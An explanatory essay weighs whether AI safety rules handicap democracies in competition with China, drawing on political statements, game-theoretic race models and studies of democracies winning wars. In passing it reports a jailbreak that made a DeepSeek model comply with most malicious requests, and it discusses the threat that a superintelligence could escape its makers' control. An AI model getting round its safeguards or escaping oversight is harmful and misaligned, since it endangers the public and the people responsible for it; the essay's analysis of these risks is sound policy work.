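# Do self-imposed safety constraints handicap democracies in AI competition?

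## The claim and what would have to be true for it to hold

The United States and China are competing to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Much of the competition is over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies build these models. Their scarcest input is compute, the processing power needed to train and run a model, which comes from specialized chips in large data centers. Governments are also debating safety rules for AI, and one recurring argument is that a democracy will lose the competition if it restricts its own developers or armed forces and its rival does not.

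A self-imposed constraint is a limit that a state, army or company places on its own AI work by law, policy or pledge, without a matching limit on its rival. The handicap claim is that such constraints make democracies lose ground to autocracies in AI. Political scientists score each state's regime type, meaning how democratic or autocratic it is, and use the scores to compare how well different types of state fight wars, borrow money and grow their economies.

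### Who makes the claim

Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the US Senate Commerce Committee, made a short version of the claim in May 2025. He said America should beat China by trying to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations," according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). Later that year, in remarks published in the committee's *We Must Do Both*, he said that the American and EU economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger, partly because Europe made technology companies seek approval in advance. This comparison is weak evidence about AI safety rules, because Cruz also attributes part of the gap to shale oil and gas, and the European rules he had in mind dated from the early internet.

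The argument came back in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed "pacing", or developing frontier AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). President Donald Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins," according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Two days later Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium, telling reporters that "we will lose our edge to China," according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

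Trump and Johnson opposed a slowdown, especially a compulsory one, but neither rejected every rule. Trump said guardrails were possible, and Johnson wanted independent auditors and more transparency from developers. Johnson also said companies could slow down if they wished. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Amodei to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." Accepting voluntary slowdowns is hard to reconcile with the worry about China. If one company slows down by choice, its American competitors can maintain the country's position, but if they all slow down, the country loses as much time as it would under a compulsory slowdown.

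The military version of the claim is blunter. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) in which he wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. He ordered that the newest models reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and he listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that slow the department down.

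Other writers start from the advantages of autocracy. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, argued in The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries’ AI advantage* that China and the United Arab Emirates buy facial-recognition systems to watch their own people, and that this demand gives their AI firms contracts and data. She cites research by David Yang and colleagues, who found that winning government contracts goes along with more innovation and better sales among Chinese AI firms. Western firms also face privacy rules and copyright suits, which constrain firms less in autocracies because enforcement is lax. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, expects military automation to help autocrats, and AI in general to empower "those with the least scruples to deploy it carelessly." Beijing can also order a new model into government use within days, while a democracy goes through months of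 procurement and oversight. Enow, in *The 30-Day problem*, reports that some strategists call this the "democracy speed gap," though she thinks open scrutiny and reliable allies make up for much of it.

### The case against it

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) accepts that AI raises real security problems but argues, for three reasons, that dropping safety rules would not solve them. First, a lead in AI does not last because capabilities spread quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Second, good rules often help an industry because investors and developers know what to expect. Third, a country that removes safeguards makes hacking tools and biological weapons easier for everyone to get, including its enemies. The second reason most needs support, since much of the research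 he cites concerns environmental regulation and applies to AI only by analogy.

The blogger Scott Alexander accepts the premise of a race but disputes the size of the handicap. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he estimates that the safety testing in recent state bills would cost a large developer perhaps $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train a next-generation model. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delay would bring the figure closer to 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for likely future requirements, such as outside audits, and estimates that an American compute advantage of 10 to 1 would shrink to about 9.8 to 1.

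Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If time tracks the logarithm of compute, the loss he describes is three to six days. These are one writer's estimates, and they cover only disclosure and testing. A rule that made developers wait three months before training their next model would set them back about three months, however little money it cost. His estimates are therefore a better response to Cruz than to Johnson, who was talking about a moratorium.

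Autocracies' supposed data advantage also looks smaller for frontier AI than for surveillance. *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay written for the newsletter *Navigating AI Risks* when GPT-4 was new, points out that state surveillance data mostly helps with facial recognition. Large language models learn from the internet, which was 60.4 percent English and 1.4 percent Chinese.

Some politicians draw the opposite conclusion from Trump's. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called in the same week for "decisive action" to slow AI development, AsiaOne reports.

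### Four premises

As a reason to reject a particular constraint, the handicap claim rests on four premises:

1. The constraint slows the democracy's AI or makes it weaker.
2. The rival is not equally constrained.
3. The loss is large enough to change who leads.
4. Losing the lead costs more than the accidents that the constraint prevents.

If a constraint slows only one side, that side loses some ground. Whether the loss matters depends on its size, and whether a government should accept it depends on what it gets in return.

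How much a constraint slows AI varies widely from rule to rule. A duty to publish a safety policy takes up some lawyers' time, while a ban on training above a certain size would stop larger training runs outright. Some rules push technology forward. Navigating AI Risks gives the example of credit card fraud, where Congress limited cardholders' liability in 1974. Payment companies could no longer pass their losses on, and they built one of the first commercial neural networks to spot suspicious purchases. Studies of innovation under regulation and the experience of armed forces that have fought under legal limits both bear on the premise that constraints slow AI.

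The claim depends on how constrained the rival is. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require companies to file their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values," although officials dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft, as Abiri recounts. These rules are at odds with a remark by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation." Much of what the rules cover is political content. On dangerous capabilities, Chinese developers appear to do less than American ones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around safeguards), complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious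 requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Anthropic competes with these labs and lobbies for tighter controls on them, so its selection of evidence deserves some caution. Still, the two countries appear to constrain different things, which makes it hard to judge whether they are equally constrained.

The distrust is mutual. In an interview for the state-run Global Times, Chinese telecom analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would slow down and said that each wanted the others to (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Formal models of races are relevant to this premise because a theorist can constrain one side and see how the other responds. The record of what companies in both countries have done with their safety standards is also relevant.

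Testing the premise about who leads requires measurements of the present gap between American and Chinese models, and estimates of how much of that gap a given constraint, such as a deliberate slowdown, would use up. A narrow gap makes the premise easier to satisfy, because even a short delay could put the rival in front. But if the gap is narrow because rivals copy each advance within months, being in front is worth less, which is Abiri's point about leads that do not last.

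Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment plainly states the fourth premise, but he doesn't estimate either risk. Cruz has made the same judgment in a joke. Elon Musk told him there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of machines taking over the world within ten years, and Cruz answered that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese," according to GovTech. That preference assumes the robots obey somebody. If the danger is that developers lose control of their systems, it matters much less whose systems they were. No dataset can settle this premise, because it depends on comparing two outcomes that have not happened. Race models at least make the trade-off explicit, and there are a few historical cases of states that gave up a dangerous technology while their rivals kept it.

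### Four kinds of constraint, and one thing that is different

People on both sides of the debate move freely between constraints that have little in common.

Alexander estimated the cost of one kind of constraint, safety rules for developers. The best-known examples are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. By his summary, they mainly require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and tell the government if so.

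Legal limits on military use of AI include the laws of war, domestic statutes and an armed force's own policies on weapons and testing. Hegseth's strategy leaves statutes in place but creates a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. It also requires the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

Privacy and civil-liberties law includes the EU's near-ban on facial recognition in public spaces and barriers between government databases. The National Endowment for Democracy argues that liberal democracies should not pool tax and medical records with data from people's devices to train AI, as authoritarian states can. Zhang's argument is mostly about this kind of law. Even if she is right, we can't infer from it how burdensome it is to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Alexander thinks that anti-discrimination rules such as Colorado's 2024 AI Act are a bigger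 competitive burden than safety rules, because they fall on the schools, hospitals and small businesses that would use AI, and China is counting on faster adoption.

Companies voluntarily limit themselves through promises and terms of use. For example, Anthropic has committed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Google pledged in 2018 not to use AI for weapons but later dropped the pledge. Such limits can conflict with what the government wants. Hegseth's strategy directs his department to use models free of company policies that restrict lawful military uses.

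Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad, which the United States uses to restrict China's supply of compute. Unlike self-imposed safety constraints, they restrict the rival and leave American developers' safety practices unchanged. A person can consistently want both export controls and a slowdown at home, as Amodei does, or neither. If export controls have widened the American lead, that isn't evidence of how much safety rules handicap American developers, though it does affect how large a handicap the country could absorb.

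In one exception, the US government used export-control law against an American company in June 2026. It forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar explains that the government had no AI safety law to use instead. In effect, an administration that opposes slowing down imposed a safety constraint on a domestic developer. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a similar shift toward caution in two presidential directives from the same month.

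### Why the record of democracies does not settle the question

Many researchers have found that democracies outperform autocracies, a result known as the democratic advantage. According to von Knebel's summary, democracies have an impressive record in war, and countries that democratize go on to gain about 20 percent in GDP per person. Findings on innovation are mixed. The favorable findings don't prove that a democracy can adopt safety rules without falling behind in AI.

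If a study of the past two centuries of wars found that democracies won more often, it would not show that safety rules are harmless, because it would not have compared countries with and without such rules. The democracies differed from their opponents in how they chose leaders, and often in wealth, education and allies. They may have won because of those differences and despite the limits they placed on their own armies. Similarly, an autocracy's success does not prove that rules hold democracies back. To measure the effect of a limit, a researcher would have to compare the same democracy with and without it, or two similar democracies of which only one adopted it.

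The findings can still help where researchers have identified why democracies do well. One explanation is that leaders who must face critics and voters choose their wars more carefully. If so, a check on power that slows a decision can improve the result, and a safety test before a model's release might work similarly. But careful choice also produces a selection effect, in which a state's record reflects which contests it enters rather than how well it competes in them. A democracy can stay out of a war it expects to lose, but it has much less freedom to stay out of AI competition, because its rival will keep building models either way.

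## What formal models say about safety in a race

Economists and political scientists study races with game theory. They specify what each competitor can do and what it wants, then work out what each would choose given the others' choices. If only one side has a safety rule, the same calculation shows who wins and how likely a disaster is. Nobody has measured most of the quantities involved, so the models are more useful for showing when self-imposed safety constraints would handicap democracies than for showing whether they do today.

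### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and several later models build on it. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

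A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. Teams might reach it through a race to the bottom, each cutting safety slightly in response to the others.

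Greater enmity (e) always raises the risk of disaster. A high μ, which means that differences in skill are large compared with what a team can gain by skipping precautions, lowers it. Adding teams usually raises it. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 80 percent for five if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If every team knows every capability, the chances rise to 67 and 83 percent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead.

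There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. When enmity and μ are both low, the race can be safer if every team knows all teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own.

### A safety rule for the leader only

Take two teams whose capabilities are public, and let the leader's exceed the follower's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win with a safety level just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

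s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity rises to 1, the leader chooses 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

The payoffs in Armstrong and colleagues' model can be used to work out the effect of a safety rule that applies to only one team, a case they did not study. Suppose the leader's government sets a safety floor. A floor below Δ/e changes nothing, because the leader already exceeds it. If the floor is above Δ/e, the follower undercuts the leader and wins. The follower sets its safety level just under the floor minus Δ, because it has no reason to cut further.

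| Leader's safety floor (lead of 0.2) | Winner if e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster | Winner if e = 1 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 60% | Leader | 80% |
| 0.3 | Leader | 60% | Follower | 90% |
| 0.6 | Follower | 60% | Follower | 60% |
| 0.8 | Follower | 40% | Follower | 40% |

A strict enough safety rule on one side does let the other win the race, as the handicap claim says. A floor between Δ/e and Δ/e + Δ is the worst choice, because the leader loses and the winner is less safe than the leader would have been without it. The 0.3 floor has this effect when enmity is 1. With a higher floor, the leader still loses, but the outcome is safer because the follower can win without giving up as much safety.

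A leader with a narrow lead can do better by accepting a safety floor and losing than by racing unconstrained. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, an unconstrained leader's position is worth 0.4 to it. Under a floor of 0.8, it loses to a rival with a safety level of 0.6 and gets half of that, 0.3, so it prefers to be unconstrained. If the lead is only 0.1, the unconstrained leader can maintain a safety level of just 0.2, and its position is worth 0.2. Under the 0.8 floor, it loses to a rival with a safety level of 0.7 and gets 0.35, so it prefers the floor. This never happens when enmity is 1, because a rival's victory is then worth nothing to the leader.

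These numbers depend on two assumptions in the model. First, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If it lowered the score by only half a unit, the leader could maintain safety of 2Δ/e, which is 0.8 in the case with enmity of 0.5, and a floor of 0.6 would not handicap it. If Scott Alexander's low estimates are right, testing and disclosure rules belong with these less burdensome precautions, and a moratorium does not. Second, the follower knows how dangerous its own system is and wants to make it as safe as it can while still winning. A follower that underestimated the danger would cut safety further, and a floor of 0.8 might no longer reduce risk.

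### Luck, gambling laggards and shared knowledge

In the basic model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states have performance scores k₁ and k₂, again capability minus safety, and the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m measures how much a small difference in performance affects the chance of winning. If a safety rule leaves a state 0.2 behind its rival, the state's chance of winning is 45 percent when m is 1 and 12 percent when m is 10. A rule that binds only one state then worsens that state's odds gradually, with no sudden drop at Δ/e.

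Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also revise the earlier warning about information, finding that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. States that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and sharply cut safety to win.

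*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a version it understands well, or deploy a stronger version that is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. A laggard that is far behind, or that only mildly dislikes its rival, doesn't risk the stronger version. A capable laggard facing a bitter enemy does, and it may push the leader into taking greater risks as well. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up. A rival that is behind but still in contention may therefore be more reckless than one that has drawn level, which complicates the case for keeping as long a lead as possible.

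A leader can do harm by sharing its safety research. Stafford and colleagues find a "risk compensation" effect, in which states are tempted to deploy more powerful versions of a technology sooner when it becomes safer, so small improvements in safety can raise the total risk. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the risk, and that level is lower when enmity is high. A leader can also share discoveries as part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return for the leader's other discoveries. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being first are high, whether it is depends on the size of the gap between the two.

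The computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors use an evolutionary model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which successful strategies spread through a population of developers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) sets out the underlying game. Developers choose in each of many rounds whether to follow safety precautions. They share the market in proportion to their speed. Those who skip precautions may be found out and earn nothing, and a disaster is more likely the more often the winner has skipped them.

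In formal models of a race, regulation helps when everyone would be better off if all developers acted safely, but unsafe developers still do better individually. When disasters are unlikely and speed brings large benefits, a rule requiring safe behavior would do harm because such behavior is not the best collective outcome. Adding developers widens the range of conditions in which regulation is needed, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer, who then wins. This supports the claim that safety constraints are a handicap when they bind only some developers. Politicians cite the incentive to cut corners as an argument against regulation, but in these models that incentive is the reason regulation is needed.

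### Slowing down while the rival keeps going

None of these models asks how long a leader could pause before a rival overtook it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, does. His follower advances in two ways, through its own research at speed a and by absorbing a fraction δ of the gap G each month. If the leader stops, the follower draws level after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

A follower has less left to copy as the gap closes, so it slows down, and the leader stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. He took both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to them, so the 12 months is an assumption. The reasoning about copying holds more generally. A leader that slows down without stopping stays ahead indefinitely if it still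 advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. If it advances more slowly than that, the follower eventually catches up, unless the leader finishes the race first.

Gan also estimates, again from assumed figures, that the risk of catastrophe in this scenario is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27 percent if both pause. Nearly all the benefit of a one-year pause therefore comes from the leader's own restraint, which counts against the view that slowing down is pointless unless China agrees to it.

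A monthly ceiling on risk did less well in the model. It made the leader's own program safer but increased the danger to the world, because it slowed the leader late in development, when AI was very capable and the follower could catch up. A rule's effect can depend as much on what it slows and when as on how long the delay lasts.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two rivals would slow down without any agreement or law. The players are profit-seeking firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms face the risk of a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate β with its rival's. Write λ for the overall level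 of danger that racing would bring. Then:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are possible.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider λ = 0.9. If the rival will race whatever happens, a leader earns 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing at once. That loss of about 1.5 percent is enough to make the leader race. Both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. Above the upper threshold, a leader gains from slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

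The claim that safety constraints handicap democracies is therefore weakest when the danger is greatest, as long as both sides see the danger. Two politicians who agree about China can still reach opposite conclusions about a slowdown if one thinks catastrophe is probable and the other thinks it is unlikely.

### Can a race to superintelligence defeat itself?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is self-defeating. The race seems worth running to those who believe superintelligence would give its owner decisive power over everyone else. If that belief is true, the race is also extremely dangerous.

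*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a closely related case based on three risks. First, at most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. Second, a country that expects its rival to gain decisive power soon has a reason to attack first, or to fear an attack, which could make both sides quick to use force in a crisis. Third, a system powerful enough to dominate a superpower might escape its makers' control, in which case neither country would have won.

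The last point has a counterpart in the basic race model. The gain from winning, compared with letting a rival win at the same level of safety, is s × e, where s is the safety level and e is enmity. With a safety level of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the gain is only 0.2. As competition drives s toward zero, the gain also approaches zero, however much the two sides dislike each other.

A natural objection is that refusing to race doesn't stop the other side. If China would build superintelligence regardless, American restraint might leave the risk of losing control in place and add the risk of Chinese dominance. This objection is strong if China is committed to racing and has a fair chance of controlling what it builds. If it has almost no chance, the United States gains little by building superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence,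 and that an American sprint could provoke it to do so. They favor safety measures that the United States can take alone as well as cooperative ones. The argument thus depends partly on Chinese intentions, which formal models cannot determine.

### Testing the assumptions

Most of these models end the race when one competitor wins. If leads in AI are as short-lived as Abiri argues, a country loses less by coming second, and so loses less by constraining itself. But the second program to finish can also be dangerous. Gan gets low estimates of risk by assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programs, for example by stopping the other country's program. He also tests the assumption that each program stays dangerous until it is complete. The risk after a two-year pause by both countries is 7 percent under the first assumption and 79 percent under the second. Anyone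 who cites the model in favor of a pause should say which assumption they accept.

The pressure to cut safety also depends on whether a disaster would hurt both countries. In the basic model, the follower suffers if the leader's AI fails, so it has less to lose by taking over when the leader is careless. If a disaster instead hurt only the country that caused it, and left the rival no worse off than an ordinary defeat would, the follower would get 1 − e however careless the leader was. It would then undercut only if s exceeded Δ + 1 − e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.7 without being undercut, compared with 0.4 in the basic model. Competition should therefore put less pressure on safety where failures stay local, as with a weapon that endangers its own operators, than where they spread.

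Treating each state as a single actor is harder to defend, since several American companies are racing one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three such companies, each initially devoting half its compute to capabilities research, with an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one company cuts this research almost to nothing, the other two reduce their share of compute only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. If a common rule makes all three cut back equally, the risk falls to 6 percent. The voluntary slowdown that Johnson and Sacks were willing to accept therefore reduces the risk by about a quarter as much as the binding rule. The model includes no foreign competitor, so it can't show how much of the common rule's advantage would survive Chinese competition.

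Competition also reduces the benefits of safety spending. When Gan raises every company's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, the companies respond by shifting compute from serving customers to capability research, which rises from 50 to 75 percent. The risk falls to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety spending.

Rivals may not distinguish companies from states either. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reports that Chinese military researchers linked AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, to American capabilities more broadly. A company's restraint or recklessness could then affect how another government judges the whole country.

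### Where a democratic advantage could enter

The competitors in these models differ mainly in capability, and sometimes in how much safety research they do. The basic models leave out regime type, although Emery-Xu and colleagues consider it as an extension. The models cannot by themselves show whether democracy helps or hurts, but they do indicate which features of a democracy would matter.

Open institutions could affect safety most directly through the size of a country's lead, Δ. If they attract better researchers, more capital or more useful allies, they increase Δ, and a country with a larger lead can take more precautions and still stay ahead. A democratic advantage in innovation would then make safety constraints easier to bear, even if the constraints themselves did not increase innovation.

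Enmity between competitors may depend on their political systems. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, while Russia might. Democracies may find it easier to let one another lead, but enmity may be unusually high between a democracy and an autocracy because each fears living under the other's system. Developers can also make losing less bad for their rivals by promising to share extreme profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies this proposal with a version of the Armstrong model.

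Democracies usually reveal more about themselves, through legislatures, courts and the press. Whether this helps depends on what the rival learns. A rival that learns the two sides are nearly level may start a dangerous sprint, but it can slow down more safely if it learns that the other side has done so. Fudenberg and Koh find that if companies keep their newest models secret for long enough, pacing can break down, because a company that cheats can build a lead before anyone responds. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they study rivals who can each stop for good. If each can immediately see when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both stop at a predictable point. If news travels slowly, or trust is low, they may race until disaster. Faster news doesn't always help, because it can tempt each side to wait for the other to stop first.

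A country that others trust can make a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because breaking it would harm the country that made it. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that American restraint would serve American interests and would not be a favor to adversaries. But a rival will respond only if it believes that the restraint is real and will last. A statute with public reporting is easier to check than a secret order, but the next election can reverse it. A good reputation also cannot replace inspection for long. Gan calculates that in a mutual pause, growing stocks of computer chips would cut the time a follower needs to catch up in secret from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. In his main example, neither country would find the necessary monitoring worthwhile after about 19 months.

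## Statistical studies of whether democracies win wars

If open debate and accountable leaders make a country a stronger competitor, they should also help it win wars, and researchers have two centuries of outcomes to compare. Many people expected the opposite, including Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought democracies inferior in foreign affairs, and John F. Kennedy, who said that a democracy is at a disadvantage against a system of government built mainly for war. They made an older and broader version of the handicap claim, in which democracy itself is the burden rather than any particular rule.

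### The record since 1815

Dan Reiter and Allan Stam's *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory* (1998) analyzed all wars between states from 1816 to 1982, counting each state in each war as one observation. It measured regime type on a standard index from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic), with 6 as the usual cutoff for a democracy. Democracies that started wars were more likely to win than other initiators, by a margin that chance alone would rarely produce. Democracies that were attacked also won more often than other targets, though the relationship was weaker.

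*Democracies at War* (Reiter and Stam, 2002) reports that democracies have won more than three quarters of their wars since 1815. They won 93 percent of the wars they started and 63 percent of those in which another state attacked them.

These rates could simply reflect stronger armies. Reiter and Stam therefore used a probit model, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of winning while the others stay fixed:

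P(win) = Φ(b₁ × democracy × initiator + b₂ × democracy × target + other factors)

"Initiator" equals 1 for a state that started the war and 0 otherwise, "target" is the reverse, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. The other factors include the capabilities of the state and its allies, the quality of its troops, the terrain and each side's strategy.

When Michael Desch reran the book's main model on its 197 observations for *Democracy and Victory* (2002), he got 0.068 for b₁ and 0.064 for b₂. With the first estimate, an initiator that would have an even chance of winning if its democracy score were 0 would have a 25 percent chance with a score of −10 and a 75 percent chance with a score of 10. That effect is large but imprecisely estimated, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between the two extremes runs from 7 to 79 percentage points.

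### Better choices or better soldiers

Reiter and Stam offer two explanations. One is that elected leaders choose their wars carefully, because voters can remove a leader who starts and loses a war, while an autocrat can often suppress the discontent and stay in power. The other is that elected leaders get better information, because journalists and opposition politicians can attack a bad plan in public and officers promoted on merit can give unwelcome advice. This creates a selection effect, because many of the wars that democracies would have lost never enter the data.

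Reiter and Stam's other explanation is that societies built around individual rights produce soldiers who take more initiative and officers who lead better. Autocrats who fear a coup have reason to discourage initiative. Writing for Good Authority four weeks into Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, they argued that Vladimir Putin's reluctance to let junior officers make decisions had left senior officers to lead from the front, where many died. Reiter and Stam found little support for the idea that democracies win because they are richer or because they come to one another's aid.

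If the model is right, careful choice of wars cannot fully explain why democracies win. A democracy under attack has not chosen its war, yet the estimate for targets (b₂) is almost as large as the estimate for initiators (b₁). Something else must help democracies that are attacked, possibly better soldiers.

Education, rather than democracy, may explain why some armies' soldiers fight better. In Ball, Reiter and colleagues' *Exchange on Democracy and Victory* (2011), the political scientist Alexander Downes cites research by Stephen Biddle and Stephen Long on the casualties that armies inflict and suffer. Once Biddle and Long accounted for human capital, such as education, regime type no longer made a significant difference. Reiter and Stam's explanation could still be right if democracy produces an educated population, but not if education produces both democracy and good soldiers.

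### Were the wars fair tests?

By Desch's count from the same record, states with a democracy score of at least 6 won 23 of the 28 wars they fought to a decision, and the more democratic side won 36 of 51 wars in a wider set. He argues that most of these wars provide little evidence about democracy, because one side was far stronger, cared far more about the result, or won with an autocratic ally doing most of the fighting.

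Desch's main example is World War II, which is usually counted in the data as one war that the democracies won. He splits it into three. In 1940 Germany quickly defeated Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, although together they were slightly stronger than Germany on paper. In the later European war, about 75 percent of German casualties fell on the eastern front, against the Soviet Union. In the Pacific, the Allies had 13 times Japan's iron and steel production.

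After removing such cases, Desch was left with 21 wars, and the more democratic side won 12 of them. He also reran a simple version of Reiter and Stam's model on 34 observations he considered fair tests, and democracy was no longer statistically significant. In the exchange that accompanies Desch's *Democracy and Victory* (2003), Reiter and Stam replied that he had skewed the results by sharply cutting the number of cases.

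Desch's own figures partly support them. The estimated effect of democracy hardly changed, from 0.0359 in the full data to 0.0364 in his reduced set. The standard error, which measures uncertainty, rose from 0.014 to 0.031 because only 34 observations were left. His test therefore had too few observations to show whether the advantage vanishes in a fair fight.

Desch also argues that even in the full data democracy matters much less than power. One more point on the democracy scale raises an initiator's chance of winning by about 0.027, while one more unit of capabilities raises it by 1.475. Power may well matter more, but this comparison doesn't establish it because the units are not comparable. Democracy scores span 20 points, over which 0.027 adds up to about 0.5. A full unit of capabilities can't be a realistic change, since no probability can rise by more than 1.

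His argument about confounding is harder to answer. A confounder is something that causes both of the things a researcher is trying to connect. Wealth, education, safe borders and strong allies all make democracy more likely, and they also help states win wars. Britain has won 81 percent of its wars since 1648, most of them before it was a democracy in the modern sense, and 89 percent of its wars in the post-1815 data. The corresponding figures for France are 58 and 56 percent. Each country's win rate is similar in both periods, as one would expect if geography and wealth explained the results. Two countries can't prove this, but a few countries also dominate the original finding. Britain, Israel and the United States account for about 56 percent of the observations of the most democratic states and 75 percent of those states' victories.

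### Draws, and Johnson's decision to fight in Vietnam

Reiter and Stam's main analysis left out wars that ended in a draw. Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, included them because a leader who starts only winnable wars should avoid stalemates as well as defeats. He also added states that joined a war after it began. Democracies still won somewhat more often than autocracies, whether they started the war, were attacked or joined later, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

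Reiter and Stam answered that Downes had combined two kinds of regime that their theory separates. In one version of the theory, democracies do best, mixed regimes do worst and full autocracies fall in between. If the model allows for that curve, they say, democracies that start wars keep a significant advantage even with nearly all of Downes's changes. Downes replied that a curve fits the data no better than a straight line. In a response printed by Ball and colleagues, Reiter says he and Stam used a curve because their theory predicts one, not because it fits best.

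That is a reasonable basis for testing a curve, but the book also has a straight-line version of the theory, and a result that holds in only one version is fragile. The curve is also less encouraging for the United States in AI competition, where the relevant comparison is with China. China is a firmly established autocracy, and Reiter and Stam expect democracies to have a smaller advantage over such states than over mixed regimes.

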